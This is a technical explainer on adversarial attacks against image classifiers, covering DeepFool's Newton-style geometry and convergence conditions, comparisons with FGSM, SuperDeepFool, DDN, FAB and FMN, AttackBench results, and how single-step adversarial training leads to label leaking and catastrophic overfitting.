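With a single input variable, DeepFool's update is x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. An image has thousands of variables, but the boundary is defined by one equation, f(x) = 0, so its solutions form a surface. DeepFool picks the closest point at which the linear approximation is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this is a known optimisation technique, the normal flow method. They also describe it as gradient descent that sets its own step size, so the user doesn't have to tune one.

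Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, worked out when such steps converge. Let μ be a positive lower bound on the gradient's length in a region around the starting point x₀. They proved that full Newton steps reach a solution if

β|f(x₀)| / (2μ²) < 1

and the region is large enough. The first step is no longer than |f(x₀)|/μ. Over that distance the gradient can change by at most β|f(x₀)|/μ, and the condition requires this to be less than 2μ. A rugged score surface has a large β, so it may easily fail the test. Some surfaces that fail it cause no trouble, however, and the circle is one of them. Polyak and Tremba also warn that the solution their method finds may not be the one closest to the starting point.

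The theorem does not cover the many ReLU networks that have no finite β. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) develops a similar method for functions with no ordinary derivative at some points. The method requires a substitute for the derivative that gives a good local linear approximation.

In the circle example, each step ends outside the circle, so the sign never changes and, in exact arithmetic, the loop would run forever. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to push the input over the boundary. After three steps on the circle, the perturbation has length 0.9997, and the extra 2% moves the input to about (0.980, 0), which is inside. After only two steps, the extra 2% would move it to about (1.0055, 0), which is still outside.

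Later work has kept this overshoot. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool to push data points towards the boundary and sets the overshoot to the original 0.02. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, makes it adjustable and also limits the number of iterations.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each class k has its own score fₖ, and the highest score decides the label. Let c be the label of the original image. DeepFool then works as follows:

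1. For every other class k, compute the score gap fₖ(xᵢ) − f꜀(xᵢ) and its gradient wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f꜀(xᵢ).
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class k by dividing the size of the gap by ‖wₖ‖₂.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest estimated distance.
4. Move to its estimated boundary by adding |f_l(xᵢ) − f꜀(xᵢ)|·w_l / ‖w_l‖₂² to the current point.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to the first step with the new point.

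DeepFool steps towards the class with the nearest estimated boundary, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose that class A leads class B by 2 points and class C by 3. If the gradient of the gap is (1, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C, the estimated distances to their boundaries are 2 and 1, so DeepFool takes the step (0, 1) towards C.

If all the scores are linear, the inputs that get label c form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The shortest way out is through the nearest face, so DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation in one step. A neural network's regions can have curved faces, so DeepFool approximates the region with a new polyhedron at every step, and the class it is moving toward can change between steps. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this procedure to images that a detector has already flagged as adversarial,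 to move them out of their current class.

The procedure needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CleverHans reduces this work by checking only the highest-scoring classes. This is usually reasonable, but it can miss the nearest boundary. In the example above, an attack that checked only A and B would miss the shorter route to C.

### Measuring the perturbation in other norms

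The same reasoning gives an ℓ∞ version. As with FGSM, changing every input value by t can move a linear score by t‖w‖₁, so the distance to a flat boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. The smallest perturbation is

r = −f(x)·sign(w) / ‖w‖₁.

For the two-class example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, the ℓ∞ step changes each coordinate by −20/7, or about −2.86, whereas the ℓ2 step changes one coordinate by −3.2. With several classes, DeepFool also uses ‖wₖ‖₁ to decide which boundary is nearest.

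In a two-class problem, this step has the same direction as an FGSM step. FGSM sets the step length from the budget, while DeepFool calculates it from the score and then recomputes the gradient. Polyak and Tremba derive the same step for a single equation, and also an ℓ1 version that changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope. In the example, the ℓ1 version would lower the second coordinate by 5 and leave the first unchanged.

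### The 2015 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, then averaged the results. They compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image and is usually called L-BFGS, after its optimiser.

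| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool produced the smallest perturbations for every network. For GoogLeNet, they were on average about 1/500 the size of the image and about 1/25 the size of FGSM's.

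The comparison with FGSM is not quite fair, however. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for every image, the smallest at which FGSM fooled the network on 90% of them. If ten images needed perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the average would be 5.5, but FGSM would score 9 even if its direction were perfect for every image.

The table's use of ℓ2 lengths also favours DeepFool, because FGSM's step suits an ℓ∞ budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks. For LeNet on MNIST, the average was 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 5 in ℓ2. Across the four networks, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 3.0 in ℓ∞, down from 3.5 to 5.2 in ℓ2. FGSM still used one ε for all images, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

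They also found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the model on every image, even with a very large ε. This is clearer evidence against FGSM, because it means no step length works for some images in the direction given by the starting gradient.

The L-BFGS method is a fairer comparison because it also looks for the smallest perturbation for each image. DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller on average, and DeepFool was at least 30 times faster. On the four smaller networks, DeepFool took between 50 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds per image, while the L-BFGS method's times ranged from more than 2 seconds to more than 50 seconds.

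DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations to change the label. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that it typically needs fewer than four on more recent image classifiers. The local linear models must have been good enough to lead DeepFool across the boundary quickly, but a low iteration count is weak evidence that it crossed at the nearest point.

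### How a weak attack can mislead

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that an imprecise attack can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a network's robustness. They continued training the Network in Network model on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool after each pass through the data. FGSM overestimated the benefit of the extra training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass. DeepFool's estimates could also be wrong, but the two attacks' estimates differed enough to show that FGSM alone was unreliable.

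They also trained the four smaller networks for five extra passes on adversarial images. Training on DeepFool images raised the estimated robustness by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network. They measured these gains with DeepFool itself, so the networks may have improved less against other attacks.

Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced robustness, and it made all four networks less accurate on ordinary images. The test error of Network in Network, for example, rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To test this, they trained on DeepFool perturbations doubled or tripled in size, and robustness fell. They reasoned that a large perturbation can turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7, so the network learns from an image with the wrong label.

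### What has to be linear

DeepFool does not need the whole network to be linear. It needs the tangent at the current point to give a reasonable prediction of where a score gap reaches zero. In the two-class case, the error bound guarantees that a step brings the score closer to zero if

β‖rᵢ‖₂ < 2‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂.

The gradient must not change too much within a single step, but it can change a great deal over the whole path because DeepFool recalculates it after every step. On the circle, the gradient's length fell from 4 at the start to 2 at the boundary, and three steps still got very close to it.

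A flat boundary doesn't guarantee that DeepFool estimates the distance to it correctly, as the earlier example of a cubic score showed. The estimate also depends on which score DeepFool uses. Consider a two-class network in which the gap between the logits is 4 and falls by 1 for every unit of distance, so the boundary is 4 away. If DeepFool uses logits, it finds this distance exactly in one step. If it uses probabilities, the gap is about 0.964 and its slope is about 0.035, because probabilities level off as they approach one. DeepFool would then estimate a distance of about 27, step in the right direction but nearly seven times as far as needed, and stop because the label had changed. CleverHans uses logits, while *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* describes the algorithm in terms of class probabilities.

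The shape of the boundary matters more for whether DeepFool finds the nearest point. On the circle, the gradient always lies along the line to the nearest boundary point, but on other curved boundaries it may not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking step each time without planning ahead, and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They considered its perturbations good approximations of the smallest ones because they were so small in practice. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this, citing earlier experiments in which the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. However, when Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10, two DeepFool implementations were among the five worst ℓ2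 attacks, and both fell far short of matching the smallest perturbations that other attacks found.

The lack of a guarantee also affects studies that use DeepFool to measure distances. Mickisch and colleagues used it to track how far images were from the decision boundary during training. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. The decline was much smaller with adversarial training. They concluded that ordinary training moves the boundary closer to the images. That is plausible, but DeepFool only gives an upper bound on each distance, so the estimates could also fall if the attack became more accurate as training went on.

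## When does DeepFool's linear approximation go wrong?

An attacker who knows the smoothness constant β can check in advance whether the gradient might change too much during a DeepFool step. The step has length |f|/‖∇f‖₂, so the gradient can change by at most β|f|/‖∇f‖₂ along the way. Dividing this by the gradient's own length gives

h = β|f| / ‖∇f‖₂².

If h is 0.1, the gradient can change by at most a tenth of its length during the step, but if h is greater than 1, it can reverse.

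### Why h should be below one half

By the error bound for the first-order expansion, the score left after one step is at most h|f|/2. The gradient is still at least 1 − h times as long as before. The next value of h is therefore at most

h² / (2(1 − h)²).

If h is 1/2, this bound is also 1/2. If h starts lower, the bound shrinks by a larger factor at each step. If h starts at 0.6, the next value could be as high as 1.1, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the circle example, β is 2, the score is 3 and the squared length of the gradient is 16, so h starts at 0.375. It then falls to 0.18 and 0.024.

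This is Kantorovich's theorem, the classical result on when Newton's method converges, adapted to a single score with many inputs. Ferreira and Svaiter (2012), in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*, explain that the method is guaranteed to converge quadratically when h is strictly below 1/2, meaning that each error is at most proportional to the square of the previous one. *A superlinear arclength endgame for corank-one singular polynomial systems* (2026) states a version that also bounds the distance to the solution, which in the notation used here is at most (1 − √(1 − 2h))·‖∇f‖₂/β. On the circle this bound equals 1, the distance to the boundary.

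Unlike the condition from Polyak and Tremba, this test needs the gradient's length only at the starting point, and the circle passes it. DeepFool can also succeed without passing the test. When it starts at s = 2 on the earlier score s³ + s, β is 12 between that point and the boundary, so h is 12 × 10/13², or about 0.71. This fails the test, but DeepFool still reaches the boundary.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a convergence result for DeepFool itself, assuming that the gradient's length is at least ζ and that a boundary point lies within a distance of (ζ/β)². The distance condition can't be quite right as printed, because whether a network meets it can depend on the units used for pixel values. They also point out that their result doesn't establish whether DeepFool reaches the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest perturbation must.

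### A rippled score

Suppose DeepFool starts at x = 0 on the score f(x) = 1 − x + 0.3 sin(20x). The score falls overall as x increases, and its nearest zero is at about x = 0.818. But the sine term makes the slope at the starting point +5, so DeepFool's first step goes to x = −0.2, away from the boundary. The score there at the start is 1 and β is 120, so h is 120/25 = 4.8, almost ten times the safe limit.

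The next five steps go to about 0.09, 0.60, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.55. The last of these points is near the bottom of a ripple, where the slope is shallow and the tangent crosses zero far away. The resulting long step ends by luck at 0.816, close to the real zero, and DeepFool then converges. If DeepFool starts at 0.05 instead, its first five steps take it to about −3.6.

Shorter steps would not solve the problem. Polyak and Tremba multiply the Newton step by μ²/(β|f|) whenever that number is less than 1, where μ is the lower bound on the gradient's length. They prove that each shortened step lowers the score by at least μ²/(2β). But an attacker who takes short steps from x = 0 moves left to about −0.07, where the slope is zero and the score is still 0.77. The guarantee does not apply because no positive μ can be a lower bound on the gradient's length at that point.

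### Why the errors make models look more robust

A successful perturbation can't be shorter than the true distance to the boundary, so any error makes the distance DeepFool reports too large.

A step in the wrong direction can add to that distance. In the rippled example, the steps to the left and right cancel because there is only one input, but an image has thousands, and later steps may not undo an earlier sideways move.

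DeepFool can also converge smoothly to a boundary point that is not the nearest one. Suppose the score is x₁² − x₂, so the boundary is a parabola. Starting from (1, 0), where h is 0.4 and within the safe range, DeepFool converges to about (0.518, 0.269). That point is 0.552 away, but the nearest boundary point is only 0.538 away. The perturbation is 2.6% too long because most of it comes from the first step, which uses the gradient at the starting point, and that gradient differs from the one at the boundary.

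A small h limits this error. The score can't fall faster than its starting slope and β allow, which sets a minimum distance to the boundary. Comparing that minimum with Kantorovich's limit shows that DeepFool's perturbation is at most about 11% too long when h is 0.1 and about 62% when h is 0.4.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point. If the perturbation were the shortest possible, the cosine of this angle would be 1. On CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of about 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

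They also found that DeepFool often goes too far past the boundary. When they shortened its perturbations on ResNet-18, the share that still fooled the network did not drop sharply until they had removed about a tenth of the length. Searching for the boundary along the same direction can correct this. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%.

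DeepFool can also reach its iteration limit without crossing the boundary. An evaluator who measures robust accuracy then counts the image as robust at every budget. An evaluator who averages the distance over only successful attacks drops the image, which can make the average too low if the dropped images are the hardest to fool. Anyone reporting the average distance therefore also needs to report the share of failures.

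Failures can also come from the software. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with no limit on the perturbation's size, one implementation of DeepFool failed on 15.1% of images and another on 1.4%. The models were the same, so most of the difference must come from the code or its settings.

### How curved are real decision boundaries?

Early work such as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) gave evidence that the boundary near natural images is mostly flat, which was encouraging for DeepFool's linear approximation. *SparseFool* (2018), an attack that tries to change very few pixels, relies on this flatness. It uses a DeepFool-style perturbation to find a nearby boundary point, approximates the boundary there with a flat surface, and looks for a sparse perturbation that crosses that surface.

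A single linear approximation of the boundary was often not enough. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that describes SparseFool's development, explains that the boundary is flat only locally. Changing a few pixels by a lot can take an image out of the flat region, so that it crosses the estimated boundary but not the real one. SparseFool therefore makes a new approximation at each iteration. It also converged better when it aimed somewhat beyond the estimated boundary.

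Universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that each make a network misclassify most images, seem at first to contradict the finding that decision boundaries are flat. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tried to explain them with flat boundaries and then with curved ones. For simplicity, they assumed every image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

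If the boundaries are flat and the shortest perturbations for different images lie close to one m-dimensional space, a universal perturbation exists with length proportional to √m. In real networks, m was too large for the flat model to explain why universal perturbations are so small. The curved model assumes that the boundary bends around most images in a shared set of m directions, with curvature at least κ. A universal perturbation then exists with length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which shrinks as the curvature grows.

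They tested this on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. Using 100 images, they found the directions in which the boundary had the largest average positive curvature, and chose random combinations of these directions. The resulting perturbations fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at one-fifth the length random noise would need to fool most images. An earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to do about as well. In random directions, the boundary looked almost flat.

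Both findings can hold because a boundary in a high-dimensional space can curve strongly in a few directions and be flat in the rest. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose that 20 of them equal 5 and the rest are zero. The mean curvature, which is also the average over random directions, is then only about 0.03, but a perturbation that moves mainly within the 20 curved directions meets a strongly curved boundary.

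*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that how easily a network can be fooled on an image depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary, not on curvature alone, and that a curved boundary can be farther away than a flat one. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explains that if the boundary bends around an image in some direction, the curvature limits how far away the boundary can be in that direction. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also observes that the directions in which a network's loss surface is most curved tend to be those in which the network is vulnerable. A low average curvature is therefore weak evidence that the surface is flat where an attack crosses it.

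More recent measurements support this distinction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to a CIFAR-10 image. The boundary was much more curved within the space these directions span than within random spaces, and more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images. They say their method corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates, so the older numbers may be inaccurate even though the general pattern holds.

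They also found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined. These partly cancel in the mean, which is another reason a low mean curvature does not imply a flat boundary.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the directions where it was close. Geometry may explain part of this. At the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary can't bend around the image more tightly than a circle centred on the image, or some other point would be nearer. Its positive curvature there can therefore be at most the inverse of the distance, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1 at a distance of 1. Training that moves the boundary farther away lowers this limit.

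### What later attacks changed

SuperDeepFool, the attack Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, adds a correction for DeepFool's direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes and calculates the gradient w of the score gap at the final point x̃. It then replaces x̃ with

x + ((x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w,

where x is the original image. This is the closest point to x on the flat surface that passes through x̃ at a right angle to w. If the correction brings the image back into its original class, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the process.

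On the parabola, the correction moves the input from (0.518, 0.269) to about (0.616, 0.370), slightly short of the boundary. One more DeepFool step reduces the score to almost zero at a distance of 0.539. The perturbation is then 0.3% longer than the shortest one, compared with 2.6% before. On ResNet-18, the correction raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72.

FAB, part of the AutoAttack test suite, extends DeepFool's geometric approach. It projects onto linear estimates of the boundary, with steps biased toward the original image, and finally searches for the exact crossing point.

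DDN separates the direction of a step from the size of the perturbation. It steps along the normalised gradient and projects the result onto a sphere around the original image, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. FMN extends this approach to other norms. Unlike in DeepFool, a very small gradient can't produce a huge step in either attack. But both still depend on the gradient's direction, so they would also step left at the start of the rippled example.

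Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations each attack found:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training | Gradients per image, last network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 34 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
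| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 49 |

DeepFool's perturbations were about three times as long as SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary networks and 1.7 times as long on the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, SuperDeepFool's advantage over FAB and FMN was mostly speed, since all three produced perturbations of nearly the same length. Perturbation lengths differed more on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the median lengths were 1.19 for SuperDeepFool, 1.53 for DDN, 1.66 for FAB and 1.83 for FMN.

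Curvature may explain why DeepFool did relatively better after adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature at an image by dividing the fastest rate at which the gradient changes there by the gradient's length. The average was 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 4.3 for one trained on DDN examples and 1.7 for one trained on SuperDeepFool examples. Multiplying these averages by typical distances to the boundary (0.09, 0.73 and 1.01) gives rough values of h of 6.7, 3.2 and 1.7. These are probably overestimates, because an attack need not move in the most curved direction, but all three are well above 1/2, which suggests that the convergence guarantee does not cover a typical image on any of these networks. Robust training reduces h less than it reduces curvature because it also moves the boundary farther away.

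But robust training doesn't always make DeepFool more accurate. On a digit classifier trained to be verifiably robust, DeepFool fooled the classifier on 93.4% of images, with a median perturbation of 5.31. SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them, with a median of 1.37. FMN succeeded on 89% with 1,000 iterations but only 67.8% with 100.

These errors can also distort comparisons between models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With pooling, DeepFool's estimate of the median distance to the boundary rose from 0.40 to 0.90, which would make the network more than twice as robust. SuperDeepFool's estimate rose from 0.16 to 0.21, or about 31%. Pooling did help, but most of the apparent gain arose because DeepFool missed shorter perturbations.

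The pooled network also had lower measured curvature at its input images, so curvature there did not predict where DeepFool would be less accurate. This may be because the measurement covers only the surface at the starting point and can miss kinks farther along the path.

### Benchmarking the attacks

In AttackBench, the strongest independent comparison, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each image, they used the smallest perturbation found by any attack as the best available estimate of the true distance. They then plotted each attack's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and compared the area under that curve with the area under the curve for the smallest perturbations. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best result and 0% if it never succeeds within the range of budgets.

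Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, DDN scored 92.9% in the ℓ2 tests, FMN 90.8%, and the two DeepFool implementations 40.6% and 32.3%. The better DeepFool implementation was about 13 times faster than DDN, because DeepFool stops once it has changed the label, while DDN used nearly all the computation it was allowed. DeepFool's low score is therefore partly due to stopping early. Nearly all the best attacks limited how much the gradient's length affected the step size, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

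AttackBench also ranked DDN first in the ℓ2 tests on ImageNet, whereas in the table above it was worse than FAB and FMN on both ImageNet networks. The networks were different, and the code and settings may have been too. Cinà and colleagues found that two versions of one attack, APGD, scored 95.9% and 36.2% in ℓ2 on ImageNet, and they traced a difference between the two to the default loss. An attack's rank therefore depends partly on the software used to run it.

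AttackBench also can't measure how far the best attack is from the true minimum perturbation. If every attack misses the same nearby adversarial example, none of their scores drop. One of its five CIFAR-10 models has a defence that obscures the gradient, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks, including their own, can fail against such defences.

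## How can training teach a model to defeat single-step attacks?

Adversarial training can make the loss surface curve at exactly the points where an attacker computes the gradient. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the examples the attack produces. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the attack starts to produce weak examples. A single-step attack is easy to weaken in this way.

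### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial examples made from the current weights. Their preferred attack was a single-step method called Step-LL:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, y_LL)),

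where y_LL is the class that the network considers least likely. FGSM moves the image away from the correct class, while Step-LL moves it towards this unlikely one. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 levels, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

At ε = 16, the training raised accuracy under Step-LL from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by less than one percentage point. But under the multi-step version of the same attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Under I-FGSM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% against 25.9%).

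After training on FGSM examples, the network classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones. It was correct on 88.7% of images that FGSM had changed by 8 levels and 76.6% of unmodified images.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label. For example, against a linear model with two classes, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and the opposite pattern to every image of the other. A network that learned to detect the pattern could ignore the rest of the image. Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked when the network correctly classified an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassified one made without it.

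Label leaking disappeared when they used Step-LL, which does not need the correct label, or a multi-step attack, whose perturbations are presumably harder to predict. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM computed from the correct label, and suggested using the network's own most likely label instead. They also found a little label leaking in the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, so nobody had noticed it.

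*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack doesn't use the correct labels. This doesn't rule out a leak, since the predicted label is usually correct. The paper also proposes another cause. In a network trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues, the correlation between loss gradients at clean and perturbed images became slightly negative for some small perturbations. A step along the clean image's gradient could then lower the loss instead of raising it.

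### Two ways to lower the training loss

A low training loss under FGSM can mean that the network is robust or that the linear approximation fits it badly. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that single-step training can lead a sufficiently flexible network to either result, because it only minimises the loss at the point the single step reaches. They called the badly fitting solution a degenerate minimum. For example, suppose that moving one input by x changes the loss by x, and the budget is 0.03. FGSM steps right and raises the loss by 0.03. Training could flatten this slope, which would make the model more robust, or it could add a ripple, so that the change in loss becomes x − 0.01 sin(1000x). With the ripple, the slope at the starting point is −9, so FGSM steps left and the loss falls by about 0.04. The training loss has improved, but a step to the right now raises the loss by about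 0.04 instead of 0.03, so the model is easier to fool than before.

In this example the network doesn't need to recognise FGSM's perturbations, because they are poor attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks, where perturbations computed on a network after single-step training were less effective even against ordinary networks.

### How much of the loss a single step reaches

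To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached on average 7% of the highest loss that an iterative attack could find, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way, adversarial training reduced the share from 17% to 8%.

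These percentages must be the single-step loss divided by the highest loss found. Tramèr and colleagues call the figure an approximation ratio, and they conclude from its fall from 19% to 7% that the trained network is harder to linearize. The paper's wording for the first figure, "within 19% of the optimum loss", would normally mean that Step-LL reached at least 81% of the highest loss. By that reading, the change to 7% would mean that training had made the single step *more* accurate, which contradicts their conclusion.

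Even 19% sounds low for a network on which single-step attacks work well. One reason is that cross-entropy keeps growing long after the answer is wrong. A loss of 3 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 5%, which is usually low enough for a wrong answer. If that loss were 19% of the maximum, the maximum would be about 15.8, which corresponds to a probability of about one in seven million. The ratio measures how well the single step maximises the loss, not how often the attack succeeds. The iterative attack may have missed the real maximum, in which case all the ratios are too high.

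The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02, so their directions were almost perpendicular after training.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss had become steeper near the images, with the average length of the gradient rising from 0.10 to 0.17. This ruled out another possible explanation, that gradients were uninformative because the loss was nearly flat around each image. Instead, the slope near an image was a poor predictor of where the loss was high farther away.

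They also searched around each of 500 images for mutually perpendicular perturbations that aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. With budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images on the adversarially trained network. For most of the remaining images they found at least 90, close to their search limit of 100. The average accuracy under a single-step attack therefore combines many images for which the search found no successful perturbations with a few for which it found many.

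### Escaping with a random step

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around the image, an attacker can leave that area before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+Step-LL:

x′ = x + α·sign(z), with each entry of z drawn from a normal distribution,

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x′, y_LL)).

They set α to half of ε, so the random step uses half the budget and the gradient step uses the rest. The attack still computes only one gradient. They compared it with plain Step-LL and with a two-step version on 10,000 ImageNet images, at ε = 16/256. The table gives the top-1 error rate, the share of images whose highest-scoring class was wrong.

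| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Replacing half of the gradient step with random noise more than doubled the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, so a higher error rate does not by itself show that training has spoiled the gradient. But the error rate rose by 38 percentage points on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with about 10 on the ordinary one.

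The comparison with two gradient steps is useful because the two attacks differ only in their first step, which is either in a random direction or along the gradient. Both then compute a gradient at the new point and take a half-size step. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, starting in a random direction caused 64.8% errors, against 58.3% for starting along the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the local gradient was worse than a random direction. But on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the random start caused fewer errors, 37.5% against 41.6%. The gradient there was poor but still better than random, so their conclusion holds for only one of the two networks.

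An obvious remedy is to train on the new attack. A network trained on the FGSM version of it to recognize handwritten digits classified over 90% of those adversarial examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

One remedy, Ensemble Adversarial Training, generates some of the training examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by changing its own loss surface. In two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the approximation ratio was 13% and 18%, up from 7%, and two gradient steps again beat R+Step-LL. The gradient had become more informative, but error rates under white-box R+Step-LL and iterative attacks stayed about as high as before. The method was meant to resist attackers without access to the network's gradient, and one network trained with it came first among 70 entries in the first round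 of a 2017 competition on that task.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues studied networks after training had finished. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that the failure could appear suddenly, partway through a training run that had been going well, and named it catastrophic overfitting. Within about one epoch (one pass through the data), robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while robustness to the single-step attack remains.

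They also found a way to avoid it in many cases with little extra computation. Their version of FGSM training computes the gradient at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image, takes one step of size α from that point, and clips the result back to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points.

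| Training attack | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The version with α = 10/255 took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD. Stopping early also preserved some robustness, but it ended training before the network was accurate on ordinary images.

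*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one collapse. Until around epoch 23, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Then accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so gradients that had been nearly parallel became almost perpendicular.

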